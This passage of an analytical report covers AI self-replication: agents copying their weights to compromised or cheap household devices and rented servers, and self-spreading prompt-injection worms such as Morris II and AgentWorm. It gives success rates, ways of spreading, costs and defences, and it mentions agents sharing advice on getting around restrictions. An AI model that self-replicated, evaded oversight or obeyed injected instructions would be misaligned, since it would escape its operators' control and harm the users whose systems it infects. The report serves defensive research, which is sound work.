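| 2 | 6% | 5 | 0.6 | None, the outbreak dies out |
| 1 | 1% | 10 | 0.1 | None, the outbreak dies out |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100 | 25 | 3 days |

The top row uses Palisade's best success rate for an agent that copied its own weights, with one attempt an hour. The ten days are the median time organisations take to detect an intrusion. These numbers are mismatched, because the success rate comes from machines with planted flaws and no defences, while the detection time comes from real organisations. An agent that attempted 24 break-ins a day would also probably be noticed long before the tenth day.

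Nobody has measured the number of attempts or the success rate against machines that researchers did not prepare. The removal time is also uncertain, since the ten-day figure describes intrusions in general. An agent might be easier to spot than an ordinary intruder because it moves huge files and keeps a graphics processor busy, though Air and colleagues point out that both are routine at companies that work with AI. R could therefore be far above or far below one.

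In the bottom row, each copy makes only one attempt every two days, but R is 25 because the infection lasts for months. This is the case to worry about with cheap devices that nobody maintains. The outbreak would reach two million hosts in about nine weeks. To stop it by removal alone, people would have to clean or disconnect infected devices within four days on average, which internet providers could conceivably do.

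### Fifteen television boxes

Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* reports that people who doubt AI could spread by itself have argued that models are too big to move efficiently and that a copy could not find enough computing power. In Anthropic's October study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tried to show how an agent could get around both obstacles by using cheap household devices.

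Fifteen unbranded Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each, together ran a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4. No box had more than 4 GB of memory, so each held one part of the model and passed its results to the others. Tom's Hardware reported that the boxes together produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a word or part of a word, so a 100-word reply would take more than five minutes.

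This is very slow for an agent that has to work through a long series of commands. Anthropic estimated that on these machines, an agent running on Gemma would need 71 to 150 hours to get a model working on a new host. At 0.39 tokens a second, it would generate about 100,000 to 210,000 tokens in that time. An agent running on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B would need an estimated 28 to 51 hours. Zhou and Freeman therefore expect a doubling time of days.

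The boxes did not spread anything. Anthropic tested spreading separately, in the trials where GLM-5.2 usually reached all eight simulated Android devices from its own server. It got into each device through a debugging connection that needed no password and installed a much smaller model there. The experiment with the boxes showed that a model can run on cheap ones, but neither experiment showed a model spreading from one cheap box to another.

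The open connection is more realistic than it sounds. Volný's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* points out that some of the boxes in the Kimwolf botnet left the factory with the same connection open. An agent would need little skill to enter those boxes, but Kimwolf's operators also needed little skill and did it without AI.

A better argument for using a model is that it can deal with unfamiliar hardware. In another test, Qwen3.5-9B got a model running on eight of nine types of machine, from small hobbyist boards to data-centre processors. The author of a conventional worm would have to prepare for each type in advance.

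### What two million boxes would be worth

Anthropic also estimated what a botnet of Kimwolf's size could do. Two million boxes in groups of 15 would run about 133,000 copies of Gemma, with the combined output of roughly 40 H100s (graphics processors common in data centres), or one H100 for every 50,000 boxes.

At the rental prices Air and colleagues give, 40 H100s cost between $100 and $160 an hour, so nobody who wanted only computing power would infect two million homes to get it. The advantage of the boxes is that no company can switch them all off. A botnet of that size can also still flood websites with traffic, as Kimwolf did.

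Even this estimate is optimistic, because the 15 test boxes shared a local network, which Tom's Hardware noted helped them considerably. Boxes in different homes would have to communicate over the internet. If the data for each token pass once through all 15 boxes, and each step takes a tenth of a second longer, a token takes 4.1 seconds instead of 2.6. Some ways of splitting a model require many more exchanges per token and would add much more delay. The constant traffic between boxes would also make the botnet easier to detect.

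Tom's Hardware was less convincing when it calculated that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 agent-years, even at 28 hours each. That figure is the total work, which a growing number of agents would share, so the elapsed time could be much shorter. If each group of 15 devices could set up another group in 71 to 150 hours and never failed, one group would become about 133,000 after 17 doublings, or about seven to fifteen weeks. Real agents would take longer because they would fail often and run short of easy targets.

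### The forecast and its critics

Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters can already do many of the separate steps of replication but make mistakes when combining them. They forecast that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, these models will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026, and that small replicators "may be possible soon after."

The forecast is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. A small model could reach GLM-5.2's score and still be worse at replication, since two models with the same score can have different strengths. GLM-5.2 has completed the sequence only in simplified tests. A more capable small model would still produce 0.39 tokens a second on the same boxes unless somebody made it more efficient, although it might make fewer mistakes and so need fewer tokens.

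Some critics objected to claims that went beyond the experiments. A month before the study, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested that within a year AI might hijack "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) described the study as apparently the first attempt to explain how that might happen. Anthropic suggested that a botnet of household devices might break into data centres for more computing power, but it did not demonstrate replication in data centres. The study therefore gives little support to Amodei's claim.

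Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that running a small model on cheap televisions "does not a security crisis make." He is right about the present danger, but that does not answer Anthropic's argument, which is mainly about how soon small models will improve. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University addressed the forecast more directly, telling Geo News that the likelihood of AI spreading autonomously is "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed."

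Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried. He told Global News that if an AI ran across many devices without a central service, there might be no single place to shut it down. That is true of most worms, including weak ones, so his point is more relevant to how long an outbreak might last than to how much harm it would do.

Michael Bailey, who studied the Mirai botnet, objected to the design, telling Engadget that splitting a model across devices is not full propagation because no device receives a complete working copy. He expects a real AI botnet to behave more like a dropper, a small program that gets onto a device and then installs other code. Each infected device would hold only a little coordinating software and take its instructions from elsewhere in the network.

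If Bailey is right, Anthropic's hardware estimates describe a harder way to spread than necessary. A dropper could be as small as an ordinary worm and infect a television in seconds, while a few more powerful machines ran the model. Tom's Hardware suggested a similar hybrid in which ordinary code handles routine work and the agent calls a model only when something unexpected happens.

### Borrowing a graphics processor

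Guan and colleagues at the University of Toronto tested a worm that didn't need to run its model on every machine it infected. It installed a copy of the model on machines with a graphics processor. On weaker devices it installed only the harness, which sent queries to an infected machine that could run the model. A printer or camera could therefore take part in attacks even though it couldn't run the model that planned them.

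This arrangement removes most of the delay from moving weights, because only machines with graphics processors receive them. The rest need only a small program and a connection, so the worm can also use devices that Palisade's agents could not have copied themselves onto.

The worm still depends on machines powerful enough to run its model. Guan and colleagues stress that no single machine is essential, because the worm can keep copies of the model on several of them. But these machines may be a small minority of the infected hosts, and if defenders clean them faster than the worm finds new ones, the weaker devices will eventually have no model to query.

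For the worm to last, each infected machine with a graphics processor must lead, on average, to the infection of at least one more before it is cleaned, either directly or through a weaker device. Suppose the model on one machine supports enough attacks to enter 20 hosts a day, and one host in 200 has a suitable processor. That machine then produces one new copy of the model every ten days, on average. If organisations also take ten days to find and clean these machines, the worm only just sustains itself, even though each copy of the model has helped it enter 200 hosts. If defenders halved that time, the number of copies would fall.

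The worm's supply of models would grow faster in an organisation with many graphics processors, such as a university or an AI company. In a small office, it might find no graphics processors and have to rely on a machine on another network. A firewall that blocks unfamiliar outgoing connections could cut it off from that machine.

### Renting instead of stealing

Agents might also pay for their computers. METR's 2024 threat model of rogue replication concerns agents that acquire resources, and rented servers are one such resource. An agent that rents a server doesn't have to find a security flaw in it or avoid being detected as an intruder, but it needs money and an account that the hosting company accepts.

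A single processor able to run Palisade's smaller models rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. A copy that earns twice its rent can pay for one more copy, and one that earns less than its rent will eventually lose its server. Ten thousand rented copies would cost $240,000 to $480,000 a day, and two million would cost at least $48 million a day, if that many processors were available to rent. Criminals make money online, but the agents would have to earn these sums while hiding the money's source. None of the 2026 replication experiments tested whether an agent could do that.

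Copying a model and getting it running has become much easier for the best agents since METR published its threat model. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, tested seven advanced models on the components of replication and reported in December 2025 that the best ones did consistently well at obtaining computing, such as by navigating a hosting company's website, but struggled to copy themselves onto the new machine and keep access to it. By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could install a working copy of another model in most of Palisade's runs.

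Computing needs have changed as well. In Palisade's tests, a model with 27 billion parameters that runs on one rented processor did better than a model with 122 billion that needs two of a more expensive type. The experiments in Toronto and at Anthropic added ways to use devices that cannot run a whole model. There has been less research on how AI agents keep access to the computers they reach. Palisade ended its longest chain of copies after less than three hours, and the Toronto worm ran for a week on a network where nobody was trying to remove it.

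## Can instructions spread between AI agents without copying the model?

A self-copying prompt avoids the delays of moving weights and finding a computer that can run them, because every agent it reaches already has a model. Only a short text has to be sent, and a page of 3,000 characters is about 3 kilobytes. That is eight times the size of Slammer but 40 million times smaller than the largest set of weights that Palisade's agents moved.

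### How an agent mistakes text for an instruction

A language model receives all its input as one sequence of text. When a teacher asks an AI assistant to summarise a parent's e-mail, the model reads the developer's instructions, the teacher's request and the e-mail together. If the e-mail contains a sentence telling the assistant to do something else, the model may follow it, even though the e-mail is only meant to be summarised. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and self-copying prompts rely on it. Models generally give priority to instructions from their developers and operators, but *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) notes that malicious text from outside can still override those instructions. It also concludes that letting an agent read something can be more dangerous than letting it write, the reverse of what security engineers usually assume.

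*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) compares the problem to the buffer overflow that the Morris worm exploited, because in both cases a computer treats incoming data as instructions. Checking the length of each request prevents an overflow, but an AI assistant has no check that simple, because people often want it to act on what an e-mail says, such as a request to move a meeting.

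### Morris II

Morris II was the first demonstration of a self-copying prompt. Cohen and colleagues tested it on an e-mail assistant they had built. The assistant stored every message, and before answering a new one it looked up old messages on similar subjects to give the model background.

Suppose Anna's assistant has stored an infected message. When Ben writes to Anna, her assistant may look up that message as background. The model follows the instructions in the message and copies them into the reply to Ben, along with e-mail addresses and phone numbers from Anna's other messages. Ben's assistant stores the reply, so his later replies can infect other people's assistants. Unlike ILOVEYOU, the message spreads without either of them opening an attachment.

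The researchers used 50 real e-mails from one author's account and two then-current models, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. The worm's success depended on how many old messages the assistant looked up. With 5 to 15, the assistant retrieved the infected message for only 5 to 10 per cent of new e-mails, but Gemini copied the worm's text every time the message was retrieved. With 35 or more, the assistant retrieved it for at least 65 per cent of new e-mails, but Gemini copied the text and leaked the data in at most 30 per cent of cases. The worm spread best between those two ranges, where it got into 20 to 50 per cent of replies.

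A later test used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reported that in one set-up, about one in five of the messages that assistants generated compromised a new assistant. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the study, reported that each infected assistant compromised 20 others within one to three days. If one reply in five succeeds, compromising 20 assistants would take about 100 replies, so the result applies best to people who get a lot of email and let an assistant answer it unchecked.

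Nobody released Morris II on a public e-mail system. In the 2024 tests, the assistant sent its replies automatically, and the copied text was plainly visible in them. If the assistant had shown users each reply before sending it, they would have had a good chance of stopping the worm.

### AgentWorm

OpenClaw is a free, open-source harness for agents that run continuously and talk to people and other agents through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It has more than 40,000 active installations. Each agent keeps its standing instructions in a file on its own computer and reads them at the start of every session.

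*ClawWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, March 2026) described a worm, later renamed AgentWorm, that persuades an agent to add the worm's text to a file the agent treats as part of its own instructions. The text survives restarts and includes an instruction to pass it on to any new agent that joins a group chat.

The researchers ran 180 trials on a private network, using unmodified OpenClaw software and one model, MiniMax M2.5. An infected agent could send the text directly, point another agent to a web page, or recommend an add-on that contained it. The attack succeeded in 85 per cent of trials, meaning the victim saved the text, carried out the payload after a restart, and tried to pass the text on.

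That figure slightly understates how well the worm spread. The victim saved the text in 166 trials (92 per cent), and in all of them it passed the text on to the next agent it met. Some victims failed to carry out the payload but still spread the worm.

An updated version of the study covers five models and 2,250 trials. The overall success rate fell to 63 per cent, with rates for individual models ranging from 40 to 84 per cent, so the original 85 per cent was not typical.

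### What survives repeated copying

Zhang and colleagues also tested chains of up to five steps, in which each agent infected the next. Each agent had to write out the text itself. Three of the five chains reached the end, and 20 of the 22 attempted steps (91 per cent) succeeded. At that rate, 62 per cent of chains would survive five steps (0.91^5), and 15 per cent would survive twenty (0.91^20).

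Longer chains would probably do worse. The first two steps succeeded all ten times, but later steps succeeded only 10 times out of 12. Twelve attempts are too few to establish a decline, but one is likely because models tend to reword messages, and each rewording made the text less persuasive. An order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a fellow agent, and the request to change the file became vague or disappeared.

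A text can avoid this decay if agents pass on only a web address or the name of an add-on, because the next agent then fetches the original text. The updated study measured how often each step succeeded for all three routes.

| How the text travels | Success per step | Chains surviving 5 steps | Chains surviving 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent writes it out (first version) | 91% | 62% | 15% |
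| Each agent writes it out (updated version) | 74% | 22% | 0.2% |
| Web page | 86% | 47% | 5% |
| Add-on | 96% | 82% | 44% |

Whoever hosts the web page or the add-on can take it down, as GitHub did with Shai-Hulud's packages.

The table shows single chains, but an outbreak can grow even if most chains break. If each infected agent meets two new agents and infects 74 per cent of them, the reproduction number is about 1.5. The researchers simulated 40,000 agents, each in contact with five others. If owners rarely cleaned their agents, 95 to 97 per cent ended up infected, and even with aggressive cleaning, 37 to 58 per cent did. The simulation assumes laboratory success rates, but the researchers expect real ones to be lower because other messages would distract the agents and people in the chat might notice something odd.

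In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) saw texts drift in a similar way, and found that a text could keep spreading just as well after losing its original message. They tested chains of agents that met in pairs and then forgot everything except what they had saved in files. One text promoted American dominance, but several steps later, agents were telling one another how much they depended on the type of computer and operating system they ran on.

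The researchers then had a model revise the texts repeatedly and kept the versions that spread best. Many of these included an instruction to copy them word for word, which largely prevented the drift. Xakep's *Самораспространяющиеся инструкции могут передаваться между ИИ-агентами* (2026) reported that all four texts designed to make agents perform some action survived 20 steps and some became more infectious along the way.

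### A shared weakness that varies by model

Like ILOVEYOU, AgentWorm exploits trust in familiar senders, because OpenClaw agents accept text from other members of their group chats. Both worms also depend on a common program and its users' contacts. ILOVEYOU used Outlook and its address books, and AgentWorm uses OpenClaw and its group chats. Trust also affects how readily agents are infected, since infections dropped substantially when Papadopoulos and colleagues told agents that they were talking to others on a social network.

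Agents can also share an underlying model, a common weakness that is harder to see than a shared mail program. Two companies may use different operating systems and harnesses but the same model. Text that works on one company's agent will then have a good chance of working on the other's. This extends the older worry about software monocultures to models.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much varying the harness protects against their worm by running it on a different harness, Hermes, with the same model. Hermes's security scanner blocked the original payloads every time. After the researchers adapted the worm, it still succeeded in 57 per cent of trials, compared with 91 per cent for the same route on OpenClaw.

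Changing the model can make a bigger difference. In the *Mind Viruses* chains, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. It removed the text from its own instructions and warned the other agent. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, so general ability was a poor predictor of resistance. Anthropic took part in this study, but not all the results were favorable to its models.

### Changing the model or its settings

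When Microsoft restricted Outlook after ILOVEYOU, each customer had to install the update, but a company that hosts a model can change it for all its customers at once. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, an internal testing system, had found self-copying prompts that spread through e-mails and files in simulations. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that the company plans to train future models to resist them.

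Central control does not guarantee a quick repair, though. *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026) describes a weakness that Håkon Måløy found in Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, in Word. If someone used an infected document as a source, Copilot copied hidden text from it into the new document, which could then infect others. Microsoft confirmed the problem in March 2026, but two attempts to fix it failed, and there was still no fix when Måløy published his findings after 144 days. This worm would probably spread more slowly than Morris II, because each new copy requires a person to reuse a document.

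Each OpenClaw owner runs their own installation and is responsible for its settings. One existing setting stops AgentWorm completely. It confines the agent's tools to a sandbox, an isolated area whose contents disappear at the end of each session, so the worm cannot alter the permanent instructions. Zhang and colleagues examined 50 configuration files that people had used and published on GitHub, and none enabled this setting. People who publish their files may not be typical, but the result suggests that few owners use the sandbox.

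Another setting, which restricts the commands an agent can run, blocked all the payloads, but the agents kept infecting one another at nearly the same rate. An owner who saw no damage might wrongly conclude that the agent was clean.

Owners can also add a written warning to an agent's instructions, but the two studies found different results. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that one paragraph about self-spreading ideas gave agents almost total immunity. According to Xakep, the researchers tried more than 150 variants of their texts against this defence, and none infected more than one agent in a chain. But in the AgentWorm tests, the strongest warning only reduced the attack's success rate from 65 to 37 per cent.

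The AgentWorm warning covered requests from outsiders for agents to change their own files, but not text that spreads itself. The studies also used different worms and mostly different models. A specific warning is easy to add and worth including, but the sandbox is more dependable because it works even if the model follows the worm's instructions.

### Outside the laboratory

No known self-copying prompt has spread widely outside a test. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had tens of thousands of members at its peak. They found several attempts to spread such prompts but no evidence that any had been very successful. The researchers also struggled to spread such prompts on a copy of Moltbook they built, where agents were more suspicious and unrelated posts diluted the message. The only version that spread moderately well there relied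 partly on an ordinary malicious program to overwrite the agents' instructions.

According to 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), OpenAI's agents used a public wiki in 2026 to leave one another messages, including advice on getting around restrictions. These messages were not reported to be self-copying prompts.
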